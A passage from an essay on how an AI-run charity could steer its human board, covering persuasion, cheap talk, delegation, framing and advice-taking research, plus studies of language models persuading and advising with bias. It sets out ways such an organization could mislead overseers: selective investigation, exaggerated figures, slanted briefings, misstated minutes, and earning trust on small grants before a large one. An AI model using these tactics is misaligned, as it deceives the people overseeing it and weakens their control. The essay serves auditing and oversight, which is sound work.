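Lin and colleagues tested their argument by having language models play the parties. They first gave five models 62 problems with known theoretical answers, and only OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 came close enough to be useful. In repeated persuasion games where the same side always proposed, o3 as proposer got 0.66 of a possible 0.67. When the sides took turns, whoever made the final proposal averaged 0.49. Each game was run only 12 times, and results varied widely in the alternating game. The researchers had also told the models to be rational and self-interested, so the results support the logic of the theory but don't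 show how a human board would bargain.

### Language models as persuaders

An organization would need some skill to use these methods. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) measured how well language models persuade in a setting based on Kamenica and Gentzkow's. One model tried to move another towards each of 475 debatable claims, which came from four collections of human arguments, including online debates. The receiving model gave its position on a seven-point scale from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support".

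When the receiver was the small Llama 3.1 model, senders gained little from a single message. DeepSeek-R1 gained the most, an average of 0.23 points. Over three rounds its gain rose to 1.27 points, compared with 1.04 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.62 for GPT-4o. Stronger models also varied their messages more as the exchange went on, which Cheng and You interpret as a sign of strategic disclosure.

They then trained an even smaller Llama model by rewarding it when the receiver moved towards the claim. Its three-round gain rose from 0.21 to 0.38 points, and it also improved against two receivers it had not trained with. The charity's engineers would be doing something similar by tuning for papers that pass without queries.

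The size of these gains depends heavily on the receiver. DeepSeek-R1's single message moved a small Mistral model by 1.48 points, over six times as far as it moved Llama, and even the untrained small Llama moved Mistral by 1.21. Much of the movement therefore seems to come from how easily the receiver is persuaded. Cheng and You asked 45 people to review 149 of the exchanges, and the reviewers' ratings suggested that the receiver's changes of position were reasonable, but nobody measured whether the messages would have persuaded the reviewers themselves. Because debatable claims have no agreed answer, the scores can't show whether the receivers ended up misled. However, the models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may well persuade better.

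### Looking for a persuader in the record

An auditor might try to detect this kind of influence from the board's decisions alone. Mensch (2026), in *Revealed Bayesian Persuasion*, works out when a record of choices is consistent with persuasion by an unseen sender whose aims are unknown. The test requires knowing the decision maker's prior, their payoffs, and how often they chose each option in each state of the world. In the clinic case, the last of these is how many sound and how many unsound sites the board approved.

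The record must meet two conditions. First, each choice was the best one given what the decision maker must have believed at the time. Half the sites the board approved were sound, so it believed each had a 0.5 chance of being sound, and approval was reasonable.

The second condition is that the same pattern of choices could not arise if the decision maker were sometimes left at the prior. A sender who gains from persuasion does worse whenever the decision maker stays at the prior, so a pattern that could arise that way can't be the sender's best. Suppose the board had refused 50 sites, 5 of them sound. A board that knew that roughly 33 of them were unsound and had learned nothing about the rest could have made the same refusals. A sender that gained from informing the board would have done better to inform it about the rest too, so Mensch's test rules out an optimal persuader, whatever its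 aims.

Passing the test doesn't show that the organization is unfaithful. A board with complete information also passes, because a sender who shared the board's aims would have told it everything. Mensch has a stricter version, for senders who care only about which option the decision maker picks, that separates the two cases. A record of 30 approvals, all for sound sites, fails this version because an organization that cared only about approvals could have won 30 from 15 sound and 15 unsound sites, left the board knowing nothing about 50 others, and then won more approvals among those 50. The record with 60 approvals passes.

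The board might also be poorly informed because it didn't bother to look. Some records fit both this explanation and persuasion, but Mensch gives an example that fits only persuasion. In it, the decision maker is fully informed about a low-stakes choice and learns nothing about a high-stakes one. A person saving effort would do the reverse. If an auditor found that a board knew every detail of its small grants but very little about its largest building programme, the auditor would have good reason to check who prepared the board's papers.

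Ordinary board records would rarely be enough for the full test. Minutes list proposals and votes, and the board eventually learns whether the clinics it approved were sound, but not whether the sites it refused would have worked. The board's payoffs and its prior are usually unwritten, and the organization may have supplied the prior. Mensch's conditions also apply to exact probabilities, and forty comparable decisions give only rough estimates. The board could fill the largest gap by paying an outside inspector to reappraise a random sample of the refused sites and visit the approved clinics. Even a small sample would probably reveal that about half of the new clinics had no nurses.

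## How much can principals learn from an adviser with its own aims?

In the clinic-site example, the organization chose what to investigate but couldn't lie about the results. Much advice is harder to check. If the organization tells the board that the region needs new clinics worth 70 million, the board can't look up the true figure, and the organization faces no direct penalty for overstating it. Economists call such messages cheap talk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk as one extreme and verifiable disclosure, where an adviser can withhold facts but can't misstate them, as the other.

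*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that when an informed adviser wants something different from the person it advises, it can credibly report only a range through cheap talk. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects errors in a proof, but the theorem stands.

### Why the board can't get an exact figure

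Suppose the right expansion budget, meaning the one the board would choose if it knew all the facts, is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 100 million. The organization knows the right figure but wants to spend 5 million more. The board doesn't know the figure, but it knows the organization wants 5 million more. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between the actual budget and the one it wants, so missing by 10 million is four times as bad as missing by 5 million.

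Full honesty can't last, because a board that believes exact figures gives the organization a reason to inflate them. If the board believed every report, the organization would report 45 million when the right figure was 40 million. A board that expected this would subtract 5 million. The organization would then report 50 million, the board would learn to subtract 10 million, and so on.

A rough statement can be credible. If the board listens only for "low", "middle" or "high", the organization must either tell the truth or push the board up a whole step, which may be further than it wants to go. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, shows how to find the boundaries between these messages. At each boundary, the organization must be indifferent between the budgets that the two neighbouring messages would produce.

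On a scale from 0 to 1 with a bias of *b*, this makes each range wider than the one below it by 4*b*. The widths must add up to 1, so *N* ranges fit only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1. With *b* = 0.05, that expression is 0.6 for three ranges and 1.2 for four, so the organization can convey at most three. The cut-offs between those three ranges are 2/15 and 7/15.

| Right budget, in millions | Message | Board spends, in millions |
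|---|---|---|
| 0 to 13.3 | Low | 6.7 |
| 13.3 to 46.7 | Middle | 30 |
| 46.7 to 100 | High | 73.3 |

If the right figure is 10, the organization wants 15. Reporting "low" gets it 6.7 and reporting "middle" gets it 30, so it truthfully reports "low", which gets it closer to 15. If the right figure is 50, the organization wants 55 and truthfully reports "high", and the board spends 73.3, which is more than either of them wants. The low range is the narrowest because an organization that wants more money has little reason to understate the need.

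A bias of 1 million would allow seven ranges and a bias of 12 million only two. From 25 million upward, the organization can convey nothing. In the first clinic example, the board wanted 40 million and the organization wanted 80 million. An organization that always had a bias that large could tell its board nothing useful about the right budget, however much it knew. Even with a small bias, the board may ignore every message, so the organization may say anything. Theorists call this babbling. They usually study the most informative outcome instead, partly because both sides prefer it in this example.

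### What each side loses

The organization doesn't mislead the board on average. When the board hears "high" and spends 73.3 million, it is as likely to spend too little as too much. Its typical error (the root mean square) is still 12.6 million, compared with 28.9 million if it had no advice and spent 50 million.

The same imprecision also hurts the organization, on top of its 5 million disagreement with the board. It would do better if it could bind itself to report the exact figure, because the board would then always spend just 5 million less than the organization wanted.

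The ability to commit matters even more when the organization wants every site approved. If nobody can check its reports, it will call all 100 sites favourable, so the board will learn nothing and refuse them all. With the committed appraisal described earlier, it wins approval for 60. Such an organization may therefore have a selfish reason to accept outside checks.

An adviser that always wants its proposals approved can sometimes still give useful comparisons. Wolitzky describes a model by Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller has two goods and wants the buyer to take either one. If the seller says which is better, the chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and both sides gain. The charity's board might similarly learn which of two districts needs a clinic more, even when it can't learn whether either needs one. This works only if the organization doesn't care which district gets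 the clinic. Wolitzky questions whether an adviser would stay honest if it had even a small private preference between the options.

### Asking or delegating

The board could let the organization set the budget instead of asking for advice. The organization would then overspend by 5 million every time, but that is much smaller than the board's error of 12.6 million when it asks. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) showed that a principal prefers to delegate to a better-informed agent as long as their disagreement isn't too large compared with the principal's uncertainty.

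In the charity's case, the board does better to delegate to the organization than to ask for its advice whenever that advice would be informative. Delegating also beats ignoring the organization until the bias reaches about 29 million. Beyond that, the board does better to spend 50 million every year without consulting anyone.

Dessein found that keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off unless the disagreement is extreme. An organization that could be vetoed has to consider what the board will infer from each proposal, so the proposal becomes another strategic message. A spending ceiling can work better. If the organization wants a budget 40 million too high, letting it choose any budget up to 60 million gives a typical error of about 27 million, slightly less than the 29 million from a fixed budget of 50 million.

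These comparisons assume that the board knows the bias and that the bias stays the same, but drift is partly a change in the bias. A board that delegated budgets because the organization once wanted 5 million too much no longer approves them, so it won't learn from its own approvals that the excess has risen to 30 million.

### Formal and real authority

A board can also lose control while keeping the right to decide. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In the model, a principal and an agent each try to find out which of several projects is best. The principal picks her favourite if she is informed, but otherwise accepts the agent's proposal, because choosing for herself might be worse.

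The principal's expected payoff is *EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*, minus the cost of her own investigation. *B* is the value to her of her favourite project, *E* is the chance that she becomes informed, *e* is the chance that the agent does, and *α* is the share of *B* that she can expect from the agent's favourite project. When *E* is close to zero, her payoff depends almost entirely on how well the agent's aims match hers. Aghion and Tirole write that an overloaded principal "involuntarily endorses many suboptimal projects".

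Suppose 95% of a faithful organization's proposals match what an informed board would choose, compared with 50% of an unfaithful one's. The board refuses a proposal only if it has investigated and found something better. An observer starts out thinking the organization is equally likely to be faithful or unfaithful, then sees the board approve 20 proposals in a row.

| Share of proposals the board investigates | Approval rate, faithful | Approval rate, unfaithful | Chance of faithfulness after 20 approvals |
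|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| One in ten | 99.5% | 95% | 72% |
| Half | 97.5% | 75% | 99.5% |

A board that approves every proposal has only formal authority, and its approvals don't show what it would have wanted if it had examined the proposals. An auditor therefore needs to know how many proposals the board examined closely enough that it could have refused them, as well as how many it approved.

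Urgency and large workloads give subordinates more real authority. So does dividing oversight among several superiors, since each gains only part of the benefit of investigating. An agent whose aims differ from the principal's may also withhold information that would make it easier for her to investigate, because she might then overrule the agent. In Deimen and Szalay's model of two divisions of an organization, the informed division honestly reports its conclusions but not the observations behind them. The other division accepts the conclusions, so the informed division gets its way whichever division has the formal right to decide.

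Aghion and Tirole also found that leaving subordinates alone makes them work harder on proposals, because they expect to get their way. This benefit matters less if software keeps working as hard after the board overrules it. The board of an AI-run charity may therefore have less reason than a manager of people to hold back from investigating proposals.

### People believe more than they should

Laboratory experiments support the prediction that people share less information as their aims diverge. But senders are usually more truthful than the theory predicts, and receivers more trusting.

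Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, ran such a game with students at the University of California, Los Angeles. The sender saw one of the numbers 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and sent a message about it. The receiver then chose a number from 1 to 9 and earned more the closer it was to the sender's number. The sender wanted the choice to be higher than that number by a known amount, the bias. The table compares the most informative outcome the theory allows with what the students did.

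| Bias | Correlation of truth and message: theory, actual | Correlation of message and choice: theory, actual | Receiver's average points: theory, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.75, 0.90 | 0.87, 0.92 | 95.4, 93.5 |
| 2 | 0.50, 0.73 | 0.71, 0.79 | 87.4, 83.7 |
| 4 | 0, 0.39 | 0, 0.54 | 71.6, 65.8 |

The messages contained information even at the largest bias. When a sender reported 5, the true number averaged 3.25. But receivers didn't discount the messages enough, and would have earned more by ignoring them and choosing 5 every time. Senders earned an average of 36.9 points instead of the predicted 29.5. Cai and Wang found no clear sign of learning, even in a session of 31 rounds. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found similar overcommunication among Taiwanese subjects.

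Boards usually read prose rather than single numbers. *Numeric vs. Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games* (Minozzi and Woon, 2025) compares senders who wrote in a text box with senders who chose a number on a slider. The correlation between the truth and the receiver's choice was 0.64 with text and 0.47 with numbers, although Minozzi and Woon had expected text to bring behaviour closer to cheap talk theory because people can easily be vague in words. Senders gained most of the extra earnings, and the receivers' gains were too small to distinguish from chance. The experiment had only 74 participants, mostly undergraduates, but it gives no reason to think that written briefings make readers more sceptical.

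### Language models as biased advisers

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models as senders in Crawford and Sobel's game and collected 39,569 messages. The researchers told each model the true state, its own bias and the payoff rule. Seven models produced results reliable enough to pool.

Under ordinary instructions, the models mostly reported the true number plus their bias. In the charity example, they would report 45 million when the right figure was 40 million. At a bias of 0.12, their messages removed about 82% of the uncertainty about the true number, compared with 18% in the most informative outcome the theory allows. Telling the models to maximize their own payoff made little difference.

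When the researchers said how many ranges there should be, the four models with stronger reasoning also stated a correct theoretical range in 20% to 99% of messages, depending on the model and the bias. The other four almost never did. Because the hint supplied part of the answer, the models may have remembered a standard formula instead of working out the range.

These results are less reassuring than they look. The receiver was a statistical program fitted to messages paired with the true states, so it could subtract the exaggeration. A board that took the same reports at face value would overspend by the full bias every time. Exaggeration gained the models nothing against this program, and sending only ranges would have left them worse off. Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't show what models would do when vagueness benefits them.

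### When the bias is unknown

Suppose the board thinks the organization is equally likely to be faithful or to add 10 million to every figure. If the organization recommends 50 million, the right figure may be 50 million or 40 million, so the board spends 45 million. If the organization is faithful, the board has underspent by 5 million. Even a faithful organization then has a reason to exaggerate next time, so the board's suspicion can make honest advice less accurate.

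The board can compare old forecasts with what happened, but a small bias is hard to detect. If even honest forecasts typically miss by 20 million, the board needs about 64 comparable forecasts to detect an average excess of 5 million at two standard errors. A charity that sets one expansion budget a year would need about 64 years to collect that many.

An unfaithful organization that cares about its reputation may still give its board good advice for a while. It may report accurately on dozens of small grants, where exaggerating would gain it little, so that the board will trust it on one large building programme. But a faithful organization would have made the same reports, so the accurate record doesn't show which kind of organization the board has. To learn more, the board has to check decisions as large as those for which it intends to rely on the organization.

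A faithful organization may also distort its advice to protect its reputation. If the board treats every high figure as a sign of empire-building, the organization may report 60 million when the right figure is 75 million, so that the board will still believe it next year. The board can reduce this pressure by judging forecasts against results and by treating underestimates as seriously as overestimates.

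## Do principals have settled wishes before they are briefed?

The models of advice assume that the board would choose a particular budget if it knew all the facts. In these models, the organization may hide or exaggerate those facts, but the board's underlying wishes don't change. Many psychologists doubt that people have settled wishes on most specific questions. They think someone asked to choose between budgets of 40 million and 80 million often works out a preference on the spot, using whatever the question brings to mind.

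In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic reviewed two decades of experiments and concluded that people often construct their preferences while being asked about them. He thinks the evidence best fits the baseball umpire in a joke who says that pitches are nothing until he calls them. Simon et al. (2008) credit two groups of researchers, one of them Payne, Bettman and Schkade, with saying that finding out a preference is more like architecture than archaeology. Payne, Bettman and Eric Johnson had also argued that people change how they decide to suit the task, for example by dropping options after a glance at one feature when there are too many to compare fully.

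A later book under the same title, edited by Lichtenstein and Slovic, describes people as building preferences from the available cues, even when those cues mislead them. An AI-run charity supplies most of the cues available to its principals.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

The best-known evidence comes from pairs of bets. In the early 1970s Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic ran an experiment on the floor of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas, using chips worth 25 cents each. One of their pairs was:

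- a safe bet, with an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24
- a long shot, with a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5.

The two bets, one safe and one a long shot, are each worth 9 chips on average. Gamblers first chose which they would rather play and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each. They chose each bet about equally often, but of those who chose the safe bet, 87% put a higher price on the long shot. Psychologists call this a preference reversal, because choosing and pricing give opposite rankings.

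People who answer like this can lose money without playing either bet. Suppose someone prefers the safe bet but values it at 9 chips and the long shot at 12. An experimenter can sell them the long shot for 12, swap it for the safe bet, and buy that back for 9. The person has then lost 3 chips and holds neither bet, and the experimenter can repeat the trades.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding and listed 13 possible flaws, including that the experimenters were psychologists, which might have made people behave oddly. They raised the incentives, let people say they were indifferent, and had economists run the experiments, but the reversals continued. Other economists eventually eliminated the reversals in markets where people repeated the task, saw the results and paid heavily for inconsistency. A charity's board lacks these conditions, since it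 sets an expansion budget once a year and learns slowly whether the budget was right.

Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) traced most preference reversals to the method of asking. Slovic reports that only 10% of the reversals in their experiment came from circular choices, while nearly two thirds came from overpricing the long shot. Naming a price seems to draw attention to the amount of money offered. When the prizes were things like cinema passes and restaurant dinners, reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

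People's choices can also conflict with the prices they set when no risk is involved. When participants were offered $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years, 74% chose the earlier payment, yet 75% put a higher price on the later one.

The charity's board could face the same problem with a small maternity ward that is almost certain to open and a regional hospital that might never open but would treat far more people. It might choose the ward in a straight vote and still put a higher price on the hospital. An organization that wanted the hospital could ask the board to price both projects and then fund the one it priced higher. Neither answer is obviously the board's real wish. Tversky and colleagues used "overpricing" without assuming that the choice was right and the price wrong.

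### Lives saved and lives lost

Describing the options differently can have the same effect as asking a different question. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 of them for certain. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Of 152 students, 72% chose the certain programme. A second group of 155 read about the same programmes in terms of deaths, with 400 people certain to die under the first. Only 22% chose that programme.

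If the two groups were alike, at least half the students would have answered the other version differently. The rest may have had a firm view about risk.

The effect is real but usually smaller than in the original experiment. In a 2014 project, 36 teams repeated the experiment and found an effect between 53% and 67% of the original size. Gaines (2025), in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, asked 1,000 Americans in autumn 2020 about loosening COVID-19 restrictions. The gap between the two wordings was about 5 percentage points, which could have been chance. His lives-saved wording also mentioned 600 ("200 of those 600"), which made it easier to see that the options were equivalent.

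Framing does not seem to fade once a question becomes serious. Most of the other pandemic replications that Gaines collected found effects at least as large as those in the 36-team project. In his own survey, the gap was about 20 points among people who knew someone who had died of COVID-19, though that group was too small for a firm result.

Some of the effect may come from people reasonably interpreting the wording. The psychologist David Mandel has argued that many people take "200 people will be saved" to mean "at least 200", in which case the two descriptions don't mean the same thing. A board may likewise suspect that a paper stresses deaths because deaths are the main worry. If so, the board is treating the emphasis as information, and the organization can influence it with misleading emphasis.

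### Orderly answers from an arbitrary start

Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec showed in 2003 that an irrelevant number can set the level of people's valuations. They asked business students whether they would pay, for each of six products, a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay, under rules that made it in their interest to answer truthfully. Those with above-median numbers offered between 57% and 107% more than the others. For a cordless keyboard, students with numbers in the top fifth offered about $56 on average, compared with about $16 for those in the bottom fifth.

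Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard more than a cordless trackball. The researchers called this pattern coherent arbitrariness. People start from an arbitrary level but adjust sensibly from it, offering more for better things.

The size of the anchoring effect is in dispute. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis repeated the procedure in 2012 and found very weak effects on ordinary goods and none on bets. But people probably know better what they would pay for familiar things, and few board members have ever bought a regional clinic network, so anchoring may affect that kind of decision more.

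An auditor could easily mistake coherent arbitrariness for a settled wish. Suppose the charity's first paper mentions 80 million, and the board builds its views around that figure. The board will still want fewer clinics when building costs rise and more when donations rise, and its decisions will be consistent from year to year. If it had started from 40 million, its decisions would have been just as consistent, but at a lower level.

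### Defending an answer one did not give

People can also fail to notice when someone has changed their answer. In experiments on choice blindness, a researcher secretly alters a person's response and asks them to explain it. Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and colleagues ran one before Sweden's 2010 general election. They surveyed voters on issues that divided the left and right coalitions, then used sleight of hand to replace some answers with ones that favoured the other side. Voters detected no more than 22% of the altered answers, and 92% accepted the altered overall score as their own. Nearly half were then willing to consider voting for the other coalition.

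Thomas Strandberg and colleagues tested in 2018 whether such shifts last. In their first experiment, 140 participants corrected only about half of the altered answers. A week later, their attitudes on the same issues had moved towards the altered answers, and considerably further among people who had given arguments for those answers. A second experiment with 232 people produced the same results. Both experiments covered only a short period, and nobody has shown that an altered survey can reverse someone's firmly held political ideology.

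Suppose an AI-run charity keeps its board's minutes and opens a paper with "in March the board gave priority to reaching new villages", when the board was in fact evenly divided. Some members will accept this account and explain why they took that view, and explaining it will make them hold it more firmly. A board secretary who doesn't work for the charity could prevent this cheaply by keeping a separate record.

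### Office and expertise

Boards, ministers and commanders have more experience than students and are accountable for their decisions. Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, tested whether experience and accountability protect them by giving decision problems to sitting members of parliament in Belgium, Canada and Israel. Their *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”* compare 154 politicians with 1,557 citizens of the same countries on the disease problem. The last row of the table shows the results for Tversky and Kahneman's students.

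| Share choosing the risky programme | Lives-saved wording | Lives-lost wording | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians | 41% | 80% | 39 points |
| Citizens | 36% | 71% | 35 points |
| Students, 1981 | 28% | 78% | 50 points |

Politicians were about as sensitive to the wording as voters were. The pattern was less clear in Israel, where the share rose from 53% to 69% but only 29 members took part. Telling some participants that they would be more accountable for their choice had no clear effect on how much risk politicians took. In a separate experiment with 440 local politicians across the United States, Sheffer and Loewen again found that the wording changed the officials' stated attitude to risk.

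Knowing the subject doesn't seem to be enough either. Tversky and Kahneman found the reversal among physicians and university faculty. Gaines recounts that Tversky found it again among public health officials, who reacted with what Kahneman called "embarrassed silence" when told they had been inconsistent. In Strandberg's second experiment, people with better analytical skills corrected more of the altered answers, but people who were more involved in politics did not.

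Sheffer and colleagues also studied whether people keep funding a project after a loss. They asked politicians and citizens about a government loan programme that had cost $500 million and returned less than planned. The department running it wanted another $100 million, which it predicted would recover the whole shortfall and pay for itself. Among politicians, 84% would approve the money, compared with 71% of citizens. The researchers interpret this as evidence that politicians are more likely to escalate commitment after a loss. However, politicians were no more willing to approve the money when the shortfall was $200 million than when it was $50 million, and there was no version without a loss. The politicians may simply have believed the department's forecast. Either explanation would help an organization that wants a board to continue a half-finished building programme.

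Seeing competing descriptions of a choice reduces framing effects more than high rank does. In 2004 the American political scientist James Druckman published an experiment with more than 550 participants, some of whom also read the opposing description or discussed the problem with people who had read it. Among them, framing effects often shrank or disappeared. Where the effects persisted, they came with greater confidence, so a board member's certainty is weak evidence that the wording had no effect.

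Board members may therefore gain little from discussion if they have all read the same briefing paper. Somebody has to bring in the other description, and the organization has no particular reason to write it.

### How much was there before the briefing?

The strong conclusion from these experiments is that the board had no wish about the budget before it was briefed, so the organization had no prior wish to be faithful to. Preference reversals support this, because two reasonable ways of asking produce opposite answers and nothing in the answers shows which to believe. Anchoring supports it for the level of spending, and the choice blindness experiments suggest that even a reasoned defence of a view doesn't prove that the person held it beforehand. If this conclusion is right, an organization that writes the briefing paper is partly deciding what the board wants, even if it tries to be neutral.

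The moderate conclusion is that people have fairly stable broad values but form their views on particular cases when they need them. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) describes preferences as layers, ranging from abstract values such as security and benevolence, which are the most persistent, to immediate wants, which are the least. It also proposes rules for how AI systems may influence those layers. Research on values across many countries supports the claim that abstract values persist. The keyboard experiment also supports the moderate conclusion, because an arbitrary number changed the students' prices but not which product nearly all of them thought was better.

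Another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments shows that people can have a stable wish even when their choices depend on how the options are presented. They asked 150 people to make two decisions together, one between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000, and the other between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most people, 73%, took the sure gain and the risky loss, and only 3% did the opposite. But the popular pair amounts to a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760, while the unpopular pair amounts to a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750. When the researchers offered these combined gambles to 86 other people, all of them chose the one equivalent to the unpopular pair.

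All of these people presumably wanted more money, but most of them couldn't see how to get it because of how the researchers had split the decision. Similarly, the charity's board might approve new buildings in March and a hiring freeze in September, even though it would never vote for clinics without nurses.

The evidence favors the moderate conclusion overall. The experiments mostly ask people unfamiliar questions once, and reversals can disappear with practice and feedback. But the moderate conclusion helps an auditor less than it seems to. The board may always have wanted to treat as many sick people as it can, and to treat them well. Those values could justify either a plan for 40 million or a plan for 80 million, and the board may never have decided how much quality it would give up to treat more people.

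### Comparisons that hold in every presentation

Welfare economists face the same difficulty, because they traditionally judge policies by what people would choose. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose relying on choices that are consistent with each other and admitting ignorance about the rest. They separate a person's options from "ancillary conditions", features of the situation that may affect the choice but shouldn't affect how an outsider evaluates it. Examples are the order of the options, the default, and a number that someone happened to mention. An option *x* is unambiguously chosen over *y*, written *xP\*y*, if the person never chooses *y* when *x* is available, whatever the ancillary conditions.

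Suppose the charity has two presentations of the same facts, one that begins with staffing at the existing clinics and one that begins with villages that have no clinic. An auditor finds out what the board would choose after seeing each one.

| Budgets on offer, in millions | Staffing first | Villages first |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 10 or 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 40 or 80 | 40 | 80 |
| 10, 40 or 80 | 40 | 80 |

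The board never chooses 10 when it could have 40 or 80, so both are better than 10 by this test. It chooses 40 over 80 in one presentation and 80 over 40 in the other, so the test doesn't rank those two. An auditor could say that an organization spending 10 had departed from the board's wishes. If the organization spent 80, the auditor couldn't say that, but also couldn't cite the board's approval as proof that the organization had followed the board's wishes.

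Bernheim and Rangel prove that these comparisons never form a cycle, so nobody who follows them can become a money pump. They also prove that no other test that always respects people's choices can rank more options. In their treatment of coherent arbitrariness, the range of acceptable options narrows towards a single best one as the anchors' influence weakens. The auditor can therefore use the width of the range as a rough measure of how much the presentation matters.

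The test has a weakness when the organization writes the presentations, because each new one can only remove comparisons or leave them unchanged. If the organization produced a third version, built around a fire at one clinic, and the board then preferred 10 to 40 and 40 to 80, the auditor could no longer rank any of the three budgets, and every level of spending would pass.

Bernheim and Rangel allow an auditor to leave out suspect choices, but they want the auditor to state the grounds and support them with evidence. Their main ground is that the person misunderstood the options, perhaps by overlooking something or wrongly predicting the consequences. They give the example of American visitors to Britain who look the wrong way and step in front of traffic, which nobody takes as evidence that the visitors wanted to be hit.

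The charity's auditor could give board members a short factual quiz after each presentation. If those who had read the villages-first version didn't realize that a third of the nursing posts were empty, although the figure was on page 30, the auditor could exclude that version. The remaining choices would then rank 40 above 80. If members understood the facts equally well both times, the auditor would have no such reason to exclude either version, and the two budgets would stay unranked.

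Other ways of deciding which presentation to rely on work less well. The auditor might ask the board which presentation it trusts, but Bernheim and Rangel point out that this is one more choice, and the board could answer differently if asked differently. Accepting whatever the board chooses under most presentations is worse, because an organization that can write fifty versions in a minute can always write enough to make up the majority. A rare presentation may also be the one that lets the board understand its options.

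All this requires the auditor to know how the board would have voted if it had been briefed differently, which a single vote doesn't show. The auditor could give different versions of the briefing to different members before they confer, but a board of nine is too small for firm results, and members who know they are being tested may answer more carefully than they vote. Repeating the test over many smaller decisions would give a better estimate of how easily the presentation changes the board's choices, though members may have firmer views on a clinic's opening hours than on doubling the size of the charity.

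## How far do decision makers follow advice?

Psychologists measure how far an adviser moves someone's opinion with a judge-advisor experiment. The participant, known as the judge, makes a first estimate, sees an adviser's estimate, and then makes a final estimate. The weight of advice is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

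Suppose the clinic charity's board, before reading anything, plans to spend 40 million. The organization advises 80 million, and the board settles on 56 million. The board moved 16 million of the 40 million between its own figure and the advice, so the weight it gave the advice is 0.4. The weight would be 0 if the board ignored the advice and 1 if it followed the advice fully.

### About a third of the way

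Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked 30 Israeli students to date historical events such as the opening of the Suez Canal. He then showed them other students' answers and paid a bonus for accurate final estimates. The advisers were about as accurate as the students they advised, so it would have been sensible to average the two estimates, giving the advice a weight of 0.5. The students gave it an average weight of only 0.27. Yaniv attributes this to people being able to recall the reasons for their own estimate but not see the adviser's.

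Other researchers have found the same discounting. Across 53 articles with 17,296 participants, the average weight given to advice is 0.39, though the true figure may be a little lower, because studies that found low weights seem less likely to have been published. Discounting can be reasonable. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* argues that participants in these experiments also live in a world outside them, where trusting too much can seriously harm them. But discounting only partly protects a board, since a weight of 0.39 would still move it from 40 million to nearly 56 million.

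### What changes the weight

Judges respond most clearly to what they believe about the adviser. On average they give a weight of 0.48 to advisers they expect to be good, 0.37 to advisers they know nothing about, and 0.32 to advisers they expect to be poor. So even advisers expected to be poor move judges almost a third of the way toward their advice. *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) found that judges form an opinion of an adviser quickly, and that advisers may lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one. But a board can withdraw its trust only if it hears about mistakes, and the board of an AI-run charity may hear about them mainly from the charity.

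Decision makers also give advice more weight when the question is harder. They give equally informed advisers too little weight on easy questions and too much on hard ones. When they know nothing about the adviser, the average weight is 0.35 for questions with a definite answer and 0.55 for subjective or uncertain ones, such as share-price forecasts. Choosing the right budget for a regional clinic network is closer to the second kind.

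In a second experiment, Yaniv varied the distance between the advice and the judge's own estimate, and compared judges whose first estimates had been fairly accurate with judges who knew less. The last two columns show each average distance multiplied by the average weight, a rough measure of how far the advice moved people.

| Distance of advice from first estimate | Weight, better informed | Weight, less informed | Rough shift, better informed | Rough shift, less informed |
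|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 years | 0.33 | 0.44 | 8 years | 11 years |
| 50 years | 0.27 | 0.53 | 14 years | 27 years |
| 94 years | 0.17 | 0.49 | 16 years | 46 years |

Better-informed judges became suspicious of extreme advice, so an adviser gained little by exaggerating. Less-informed judges kept moving about halfway toward the advice, however distant it was. But in a third experiment, where a computer made up the advice, both groups gave distant advice less weight. People can partly detect bad advice, though it still moves them. Judges in the third experiment gave somewhat less weight to advice that pointed away from the truth. Among the better informed, the weight of distant advice was 0.18 when it pointed the wrong way and 0.27 when it pointed the right way.

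Advisers don't seem to lose influence by admitting uncertainty. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) ran 12 studies with 17,615 participants, who predicted sports results, survey answers or COVID-19 deaths and could choose an adviser's forecast over their own. In all but one study, people chose the forecast at least slightly more often when it came with a confidence interval. An organization that advises "80 million, give or take 10 million" may therefore persuade its board more easily than one that says only "80 million", whether or not it worked out the range honestly.

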